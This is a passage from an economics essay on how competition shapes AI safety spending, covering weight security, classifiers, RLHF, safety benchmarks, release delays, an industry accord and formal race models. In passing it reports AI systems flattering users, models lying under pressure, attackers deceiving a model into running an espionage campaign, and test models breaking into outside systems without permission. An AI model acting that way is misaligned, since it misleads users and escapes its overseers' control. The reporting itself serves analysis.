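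Research on carbon emissions is just as divided. *The Carbon Cost of Competitive Pressure* (Pursiainen, Sun and Xiang, 2025) followed 3,725 listed American firms from 2002 to 2023. It measured competition by how much rivals' changing product descriptions overlapped with a firm's own. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 4–5% more direct emissions per dollar of revenue. Emissions also rose with competition when the analysis used only changes in competition predicted from exchange rates and state laws on paid sick leave. Part of the increase may come from dividing emissions by revenue, because competition that lowers prices also lowers revenue, although the study controlled for profit margins.

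That problem makes the opposite result more striking. *How Does Competition Affect Firms' Carbon Performance?* (Nerlinger, Kathan and colleagues, 2025) compared American firms in industries that lost tariff protection with firms in industries that didn't. Their ECGI summary, *When market frictions reduce carbon performance improves the role of competition*, puts the fall in direct emissions per dollar of revenue at 20–25% for the firms that lost protection. The two groups had followed similar trends before the tariff cuts, and total emissions didn't rise afterwards.

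Yet more competition seems to have done harm in China. Duanmu, Bu and Pittman (2018), in *Does market competition dampen environmental performance?*, found that it worsened manufacturers' environmental performance between 2000 and 2005, especially among those that competed on low costs. Pursiainen and colleagues attribute that competition to the tariff cuts that came with China's entry to the World Trade Organization, so the same kind of event had opposite effects in the two countries.

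The more hopeful results may not carry over to AI. A firm that burns less fuel to make the same goods saves money, so some pollution control isn't residual safety. Guarding model weights or delaying a release saves a developer very little unless something would otherwise have gone wrong. Most of this pollution is also among Trout's small and frequent harms, and inspectors can measure it. The AI accidents that people worry about most are rare and enormous, and these studies provide almost no evidence about them.

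### When customers care about other people

Customers sometimes pay to avoid harming strangers. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, ask how competition affects firms that sell to such people. In their model, two firms start level, and one of them has a chance to invent a cleaner product. It chooses a probability of success equal to

z = (Δ/κ) × (1 − γ^(−δ)).

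Here Δ is the strength of competition, from ½ if equal rivals collude perfectly to 1 if they compete fully. κ is the difficulty of the research, γ is how many times cleaner the new product would be, and δ is how much customers care about their own emissions.

Suppose the invention would halve emissions and κ is 1. If customers care a little (δ = 0.2), the chance of success is 6% under collusion and 13% under full competition. If they care more (δ = 0.5), the chances are 15% and 29%. Competition raises the chance because a cleaner product lets a firm escape a price war, and it raises it more when customers care more. If δ is zero, a cleaner product wins no customers, so the firm does no clean research at any level of competition.

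People also buy more when products are cheaper. In the model, competition therefore reduces total pollution only if clean research is easy enough, and can otherwise increase it.

Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction about research using patents from 7,060 firms in the car industry. They compared 1998–2002 with 2008–2012 and counted patents on electric and hydrogen cars as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure how willing people were to pay for environmental protection, and each firm's past patents to determine which countries mattered most to it. A one-standard-deviation increase in customers' environmental concern raised the growth of clean patents relative to dirty ones by 16% at average competition, and by 20% where competition was one standard deviation stronger. Competition had almost no effect on its own.

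Aghion and colleagues estimate that a plausible rise in both concern and competition would increase clean innovation as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide. Nearly all of that effect comes from concern, partly because they simulated a much larger change in concern than in competition. Actual fuel prices doubled between the two periods, and this accounts for roughly 20 points of the 35-percentage-point rise in the clean share of patents.

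An AI developer might be in a similar position if its customers didn't want to contribute to a disaster. But those customers would need to know which developers are careful, which is much harder than telling an electric car from a petrol one. The study also measures patents, not emissions, so it is better evidence of what firms research than of how much harm they do.

### Is pollution control a fourth category?

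Pollution control would deserve its own category if competition affected it in a distinctive way, but the evidence doesn't show that it does. The direction of the effect varies with the country, the industry and the measure, and probably also with a firm's reasons for controlling its pollution. Those reasons often fit the existing categories. An oil company that prevents spills because it would have to pay for them is controlling its own risk. A carmaker that sells electric cars to people who dislike exhaust is selling quality, and its engineers are doing research when they look for a better battery.

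Spending in any of the three categories can reduce harm to outsiders, so this is better treated as a feature of spending than as a fourth category. Safety measures differ in how much of their benefit goes to people who give the firm nothing in return. The larger that share, the less a profit-seeking firm will spend on the measure, however many rivals it has.

The three categories explain spending by what a firm gains from it, so they leave out spending that no law, customer or expected profit rewards, which a firm does only because its owners or staff think it right. Competition could plausibly reduce this spending, since a firm needs spare money for it. But Pursiainen and colleagues found that competition raised emissions less in places with stronger social norms, so some spending of this kind may survive. A fourth category would be reasonable, but the firm's motive would define it, and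 much pollution control would fall outside it. A merger would not necessarily increase such spending, because a firm with spare money can spend it on something else.

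## How six kinds of AI safety spending sort

None of the six kinds of safety spending belongs entirely to one category. Which category each kind is closest to depends on who bears the loss, what buyers can see, how the cost grows and whether rivals can copy the result.

| Spending | Who bears the loss without it? | Do buyers see it and pay for it? | Does the cost grow with sales? | Can rivals copy the result? | Closest category |
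|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave | Mostly customers, who get the bad answers | Often, because they notice errors, tone and refusals | No, a developer trains each model once | Partly, because methods spread but data stays private | Product quality, apart from training that protects only outsiders |
| Testing before release | Outsiders, and the firm if an accident follows | Rarely, because they see a summary at most | No, the cost comes with each new model | The test, yes; its result says little about a rival's model | Research when someone invents the test, risk control when the firm repeats it |
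| Guarding model weights | The firm, which loses its main asset, and outsiders | No, because they can't inspect the defences | Slightly, because more machines hold the weights | No, because a lock protects only its owner | Risk control |
| Monitoring use | Mostly outsiders, and the firm if it gets the blame | Seldom, except when it blocks them by mistake | Yes, because every conversation needs checking | The design, but each firm must run its own | Risk control in part; the rest protects outsiders |
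| Alignment and interpretability research | Everyone, if later models are dangerous | No, because it has no product yet | No, the firm pays before any sale | Yes, once the firm publishes | Research |
| Delaying or restricting a release | Outsiders, and the firm if the release would have backfired | They see it and usually dislike it | Yes, because the cost is lost sales | They don't need to, because they can take the customers | Risk control in part; the rest fits none of the three |

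### Guarding weights and watching users

Weight security is the easiest kind to classify. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it also tightened its security because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second can steal them all in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, the theft takes more than 11 days, and someone will probably notice.

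A developer would guard its model weights even if they were harmless, because anyone who copies them can sell the same product without having paid to train it. That makes spending on weight security close to pure risk control. But the developer's own loss depends on who steals the weights. A rival company would take the developer's customers, while a terrorist group would mostly hurt other people, so a developer that considers only its own losses will defend better against the rival.

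Monitoring is harder to classify because the person it stops is often a paying customer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes how hackers, whom the company believed to be working for the Chinese state, used its programming tool against about 30 organisations. They told the model they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the attacks in September 2025, closed the hackers' accounts and warned the victims. The victims stood to lose most, and Anthropic's other customers would have had the same product without the monitoring. The monitoring counts as risk control only to the extent that it protected Anthropic from blame and perhaps regulation.

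In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that screen out requests for help with dangerous weapons. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a new design used about a fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier. The research behind that design was a fixed cost that made a per-unit cost much smaller, so a firm gains more from it the more conversations it has to screen.

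### Training a model to behave

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

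Much of this fits product quality. Users could see the fault and complained loudly, and OpenAI fixed it in less than a week without a regulator asking. But OpenAI also worried about users' mental health and emotional dependence, and customers' opinions are a poor guide to those harms. A user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages their delusions. Competition for customers therefore gives a developer reason to remove flattery mainly when it annoys people.

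Because the same training makes a model useful and safe, the cost of safety depends on what the developer would have done anyway. Suppose a developer could train a model to be useful for $10 million, safe for $9 million, or both for $12 million. If it would have made the model useful anyway, safety costs $2 million. If it would have made the model safe anyway, safety costs $9 million and usefulness costs $3 million. Both calculations are correct. Anthropic's measurement of safety's share of research compute is closer to the $2 million figure, because it leaves out work that improves both safety and usefulness.

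The $2 million figure is probably better for predicting what firms do. A developer that stopped caring about safety would save only that much, because its customers would still want what the rest of the money buys.

### How learning from human feedback became routine

Training on people's judgements began as alignment research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for a way to give a system goals that people find hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of the system playing video games or controlling simulated robots, and picked the clip they preferred. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the system to do what that model predicted people would prefer. This worked even though people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

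The work was research by any definition. The researchers were at OpenAI and DeepMind, and neither company had a product that depended on the method. Nobody knew beforehand whether the method would work, and any rival could use it once they had published it.

Five years later, OpenAI was using the method to make a better product. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company applied it to GPT-3, a language model. People first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same question, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the first model to give answers that the second predicted people would rank highly. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of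 the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI used to train the original GPT-3.

A company doesn't need a safety argument to justify that. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and a developer that left it out afterwards would have had trouble selling a chatbot.

Some alignment researchers think the original research did harm because it helped to start a commercial race. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, and that it's hard to work on more difficult alignment problems before the basic methods exist. This disagreement is about the consequences of the research, but a firm decides what to spend based on what it expects at the time. So an economist who wants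 to predict such decisions should classify the 2017 work as research, even though it turned into product development.

The flattery of 2025 came from the same family of methods, with customers' ratings added to the training signal. Routine production work had created a new safety problem, which people then had to research.

Interpretability may now be at the stage human feedback had reached in 2017. In May 2025 Anthropic released free tools for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. They work on openly available models from Google and Meta, so Anthropic's competitors can apply them directly to their own products. Few customers would pay extra for such tracing today. If the tools become good enough to find the cause of ordinary errors, customers will pay for the results, and developers may publish less.

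The mix of research costs is changing too. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. As models do more of the research, more of the cost will be compute and less will be salaries, so a laboratory with plenty of chips could do more safety research without hiring anyone. But it would need to check the models' work, and that may require more people.

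### When a routine test has expensive results

A routine test can commit the developer to far more spending than the test costs. The biological tests on Claude Opus 4 did not rule out danger, so Anthropic paid for stronger security and screening.

Suppose a test costs $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that the result will require the developer to buy $50 million of safeguards. The expected cost of running the test is $11 million. A developer that has promised to act on its results, but hasn't promised to run any particular test, can save money by choosing tests its models are likely to pass. It might also put off inventing a better test.

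The label "research" can mislead here, because a laboratory would meet the official definition whether it improved its tests to learn the answer or to get a more convenient one.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer will raise the score just by making more capable models to sell. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to find out how often safety scores rise with capability. The title is their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

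They collected dozens of models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. They then compared how models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

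ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, the rank correlation ρ is 0.9, and the benchmark adds little to what the capability score already shows. If they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, ρ is −0.3, and capability doesn't explain why some models do well on the benchmark.

Scores on several popular benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, mostly tracked how capable the models were. Tests of bias, flattery and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) had weak or negative correlations with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons because they knew more.

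Small differences in method mattered. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration was closely correlated with capability and another hardly was, because the first also gives a model a better score for getting more answers right.

These correlations can mislead about spending because the richest developers build the most capable models and can also afford the most safety work. Safety and capability could therefore rise together even if the safety work caused all of the improvement in safety. A high correlation suggests only that competition for customers might have produced much of the improvement anyway, so that little of it is residual safety. The improvement is still useful, since a hospital is better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the developer's reason for fixing them.

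Later work has been better at separating honesty from knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, pointed out that tests of truthfulness often confuse the two. They asked models factual questions neutrally to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. A model that contradicted its own belief had lied, whether or not the belief was true. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

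So it looks as if developers will supply accuracy as part of a better product but will have to pay separately for honesty under pressure. Benchmarks like these may be unreliable, though. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* and found recurring problems in what they measured and how they scored it, which weaken the conclusions people draw from them.

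### What a delay costs

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 could easily have made its safety spending look smaller. If a company rents computers by the hour and stops training, its research expense falls. If it has leased them for years, it still has to pay for them but can use them for safety work instead, so its safety compute may rise without any extra spending. The accounts omit the main cost in both cases, which is lost revenue.

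The cost of delaying a model's release is hard to estimate. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week for a year before a better one replaces it, and the developer delays its release by four weeks. If the replacement still arrives on the original date, the developer loses four weeks of sales, or $400 million. If the replacement is also four weeks late, the developer still collects the full $5.2 billion, but four weeks later, which costs it about $40 million at 10% annual interest. If a rival releases a similar model during the delay and keeps the customers, the loss could be far more than $400 million.

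Some delays cost very little revenue. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to give away for free so it could run more safety tests, and released it in August. Few sales depended on the date. The case for waiting was also unusually strong, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Delaying a release is risk control if the developer fears that the release would damage its own business, but a delay that only protects strangers fits none of the three categories.

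### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, supports more than one reading of its safety spending. The company told investors that its focus on safety may attract business customers, which treats safety as product quality. It also warned that a safety lapse could cost it revenue. This is a reason for risk control, though the company would presumably lose the revenue because customers had lost confidence in the product. The company also warned that its precautions could slow its capability progress relative to rivals, which makes safety a disadvantage that competitors might avoid.

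Risk control, product quality and research can each describe different safety spending. But companies write prospectuses to sell shares, and they list risks partly so that investors can't later sue them for not disclosing them, so a warning that precautions may slow the company down isn't evidence that they have.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. On that reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever other developers do, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The economics would predict roughly this, because evaluators are fairly cheap and may reassure customers, while a developer that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead.

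Anthropic's legal form also allows it to spend on safety for other reasons. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows spending that no customer or court would reward, but doesn't set an amount.

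Some future spending may depend on how capable the models become rather than on sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. The policy is Anthropic's framework for matching safeguards to risk.

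### Where safety appears in the accounts

According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended filing attributes the company's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Investors can therefore see what donation matching cost that quarter, but no separate total for safety seems to be public.

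Older companies' accounts are no more helpful. Microsoft's annual reports define research and development expense as pay and other staff costs "associated with product development", along with outside programming and some purchased software. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, counts equipment costs and the pay of engineers and technical staff who work on new and existing products. For 2024, Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of research and development expense and Meta reported $43.9 billion, but neither gave a separate figure for AI safety. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI had also filed to sell shares, according to PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, but the filing was confidential.

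Under American accounting rules, the cost of training and testing a model before release would normally go under research, whether the purpose is safety or sales. The cost of running a model for customers normally goes under cost of revenue, as would the cost of the classifiers that screen their conversations. The difference matters a great deal to investors because only cost of revenue reduces gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by at least 70%.

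Suppose a company has $100 of revenue and spends $56, all of it on running its models. If it adds screening that raises this cost by 23.7%, as the 2025 classifiers did, its gross margin falls from 44% to about 31%. If the screening adds only 1%, the margin falls by about half a point. Spending $13 on safety research instead would reduce profit by about as much as the expensive screening, but leave gross margin at 44%. A developer that wants to impress investors may therefore prefer safety work that it can classify as research, even where monitoring its customers would do more good.

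Meta's annual reports have placed the cost of contractors who review harmful posts under marketing and sales. Their work may protect users, keep advertisers happy or prevent regulation, and the label doesn't show which. To find a budget's economic function, one would have to see what makes it change. If a developer spends more on screening after a rival's scandal, the spending is probably risk control, but if it spends more when large customers ask for screening, the spending is on product quality.

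### The White House Accord

The American government uses the language of risk control. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

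Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that did it well tended to have lower risk. It's reasonable to hope for something similar in AI, although bank risk managers can recognise a bad loan much better than anyone can recognise a dangerous model.

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to some. Each will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

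Much of the harm the controls cover would fall on people outside the companies. The controls deal with biological, chemical and cyber threats, and with models that break into computer systems. Mascellino connects the last of these to a series of accidents during testing, including four in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The companies bear only part of that harm, and calling the remedy an internal control doesn't give them a financial reason to prevent the rest.

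So far, the law doesn't either. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

How much difference the auditors make will depend on their instructions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Desai also notes that customers use these reports to choose a supplier. A developer could pay for a narrow audit and show buyers the favourable report, which would make the fee a marketing expense. If the auditor can look anywhere and the board will hold back a model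 on the auditor's advice, the same fee pays for risk control. Since an audit costs about the same however many customers the developer has, Desai warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller firms.

The December deadline requires each company to hire an auditor, without distinguishing between those two audits. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

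## What models of competition between AI developers assume about safety

An economist modeling competition between AI developers must first decide how to represent safety. It could be lost time, money, a test result or a quantity of training data. Published models make different choices and reach different conclusions about the effects of more competition. Some of the disagreement comes from those choices, and some from other assumptions, such as how much a firm gains by being first.

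### Safety as lost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. In this model, more safety lowers a team's chance of winning but requires no spending.

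A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. These effects balance at

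s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI dangerous. This is close to the franchise-value argument, except that the prize stays the same size however many teams compete for it.

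More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take the fewest safety precautions, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With e = 0.5 and safety defined the same way throughout, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if capability matters little (μ = 1), but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if capability matters a lot (μ = 6).

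*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom, which would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

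If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. This is an argument against breaking up a developer, at least if the successors can't raise more money than the original firm had.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from AGI, and more resources make AGI safer when it arrives. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous, and each firm expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

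This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical race where being first with a safe AGI is worth $100 billion and doom costs every firm $100 billion. The chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take 20 years on average to build AGI, and firms discount the future at 5% a year.

| Number of firms | Resources per firm | Share each firm spends on speed | What each firm expects from the race |
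|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Original | 24% | Gain of $5 billion |
| 2 | Ten times as much | 21% | Gain of $15 billion |
| 6 | Original | 27% | Loss of $9 billion |
| 6 | Ten times as much | 29% | Loss of $16 billion |

With two firms, extra resources bring a valuable prize closer. Staying in the race is then worth more, so each firm is less willing to end it with a hasty win. With six firms, each firm expects to lose from the race, and extra resources bring a probable loss closer. Each firm therefore becomes more eager to be the winner if anyone wins. A firm that dropped out of the original six-firm race would expect to lose $16 billion instead of $9 billion if its rivals carried on as before. The critical size in this example is three firms, where extra resources don't change the risk.

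A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two developers more dangerous, even though regulators might expect it to make any race safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

### Slowing down and spending more

In the models above, a firm that spends more on safety is also slower, but it need not be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two by holding each developer's spending on safety research at 5% while the developer chooses what share of its computing power to use on making models more capable. Knowledge about safety builds up month by month, so a slower developer knows more by the time it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them.

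In Gan's main scenario, three rivals take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they all kept to the speed limit that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. If they kept racing but each raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. If anything like this is right, delay is by far the most valuable of the six kinds of safety spending. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates.

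Whether adding developers makes each one race harder depends on the assumption about how much danger a new developer adds. If splitting the industry among more developers leaves its total danger unchanged at any given pace, each developer's speed adds less to that danger, so each races harder. If each new developer brings as much danger as an existing one, they may all put less computing power into capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

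Gan also doubts that one developer can do much by slowing down alone, since its rivals would only partly match the slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution. Both expect rivals to slow down in response, at least in the cases they emphasise, but they disagree about how much.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models safety as a threshold that rises over time, and a firm whose capability is above it risks disaster. A firm in the lead may race to some distance above the threshold, then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. The two firms pause like this only if being above the threshold is dangerous enough. Otherwise they keep racing, even when safety is improving almost as fast as capability can.

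### Waiting for a test result

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when a firm will release an AI system that may be unsafe. Their model has two periods. A firm can release the system immediately and learn for certain whether it is safe, or spend the first period testing it. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss a flaw. If a system proves unsafe after release, the firm withdraws it, which prevents further harm.

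They start with a single firm. If the system is safe, the firm earns a profit B and consumers gain C beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, society loses D, of which the firm has to pay L. The firm's timing is best for society if

(D − L)/L = C/B.

The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit. Suppose the firm would earn $1 billion, consumers would gain $2 billion, and an accident would cost $30 billion. The firm gets a third of the total benefit, so the right liability is a third of the harm, or $10 billion. If it had to pay the full $30 billion, it would be too cautious, because it would count all the harm but ignore what its customers stood to gain.

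A second firm can change this result even if liability is set correctly. Suppose two firms have systems that share any flaw, with a 20% chance that both are unsafe. The market yields $1 billion in profit each period, and an accident costs $5 billion in liability. The firms split both amounts if both are in the market. A firm that releases early on its own has an expected loss of $200 million in the first period, and it learns nothing useful because testing would reveal any flaw for certain. If both wait, each can expect to earn $400 million.

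But suppose a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market in the second period. If only one firm releases early, it can expect $440 million and its rival $160 million. The rival does better if it releases early too, so both do, and each can expect only $300 million. If the first firm kept just 60% of the market, both would wait. The two cases differ only in the advantage of going first, since the number of firms, the test and the liability are the same.

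Similar systems make this kind of race more likely. If the flaws in the two systems were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 80% to 64%. A firm would then gain less by going first, because it would be less likely to have a competitor for customers. With the 80% market share, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out.

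The opposite problem appears when tests are less reliable. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw is 25%, a test catches a flaw only 75% of the time, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If one firm releases early, the two can expect a combined profit of $250 million, compared with $203 million if both wait. But the firm that releases early would lose $50 million on average, while the other would learn from its experience and earn $300 million, so neither wants to go first. An early release works like research that a rival can use for free, so each firm does too little of it.

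What Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profit. Society is better off when both firms wait if an accident would do enough harm to other people and the two periods matter about equally.

Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with the same two firms coordinating their releases. Their result therefore bears more on whether developers should be able to agree on a release date than on how many developers there should be. They also leave out how much firms invest in safety, so their result can't show whether competition would shrink a testing budget.

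### Training that prevents accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more favorable account of how competition affects safety. In its model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's AI in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider bears none of that harm directly.

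Safety is training data. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of data that went into safety training, a is what a unit would cost with perfect training, b is the size of the accident problem, and β is how quickly training reduces it. With β = 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. An agency that trains more has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so safety helps it compete.

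This business stealing generally leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. That doesn't mean that adding agencies raises safety. Under Tsoy's formulas, with β = 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, the amounts of training behind each agency's chatbot compare as follows if each of two agencies chooses 100:

| Number of agencies | What each chooses | Best for the industry's profit | Best for firms and customers together |
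|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |

Each agency trains 17% less when there are five agencies instead of two, for the same reason as in Daughety and Reinganum's fixed-cost model. This is consistent with competition leading agencies to overinvest, because overinvestment is measured against a benchmark that falls even faster than their investment does. In this example, agencies still invest slightly less than would be best if customers' interests were also counted, but they could exceed that level too if there were more of them or they were closer substitutes.

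These figures apply when agencies do some of the safety training themselves. The provider can also train the model before selling access to it, and that training helps every agency. The provider therefore has more reason to invest when there are more agencies, and with enough of them it may do all the training. But it negotiates its fee with each agency separately, after it has paid for the training, and gets only part of what the training is worth to them. It may invest less as a result than the agencies would together be willing to pay for.

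Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, so the result is no reason to worry less about it. The competing firms are the AI developer's customers, and the developer itself has no rivals in the main model. The results therefore have more to do with whether a developer sells to two travel agencies or five, and a regulator can't use them to predict what would happen if OpenAI split in two.

### When a safety rule lowers safety

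*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also treats safety as a selling point. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to improve the model's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. A minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

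Suppose safety is measured in points. Each point brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds s points spends (s²/100) million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds 25 points. The product then has 50 points, and each company makes $18.75 million after costs.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell nothing below 40 points. The product already has 50, but the rule lowers its safety to 40. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to add all 40 points to meet the rule. The developer then collects half of $40 million, or $20 million, at no cost, which is more than it made before. The specialist makes only $4 million, but that's better than leaving the market.

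A strong rule for both companies works much better. If the developer has to add at least 50 points and the finished product has to reach 100, each company adds 50 and makes $25 million. Both gain from this rule, though neither would follow it alone, because each point that one company pays for also brings revenue to the other.

Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, although safety is a feature of the product in both models. This is probably because the two companies' efforts combine differently. Tsoy's agencies top up the provider's safety work until it reaches their target, so a standard below that target makes no difference. The specialist in the example adds 25 points to whatever the developer has built, so without a rule, a developer that does less safety work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A rule that requires the specialist to make up any shortfall removes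 that penalty.

### What the category explains

The largest disagreement between the models comes from how they define safety. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, so in their model being careful can only make a team less likely to win. If safety added to the score instead, every team would choose as much of it as possible, however many teams were competing. Tsoy comes close to assuming this, since safety training makes a firm more competitive in that model.

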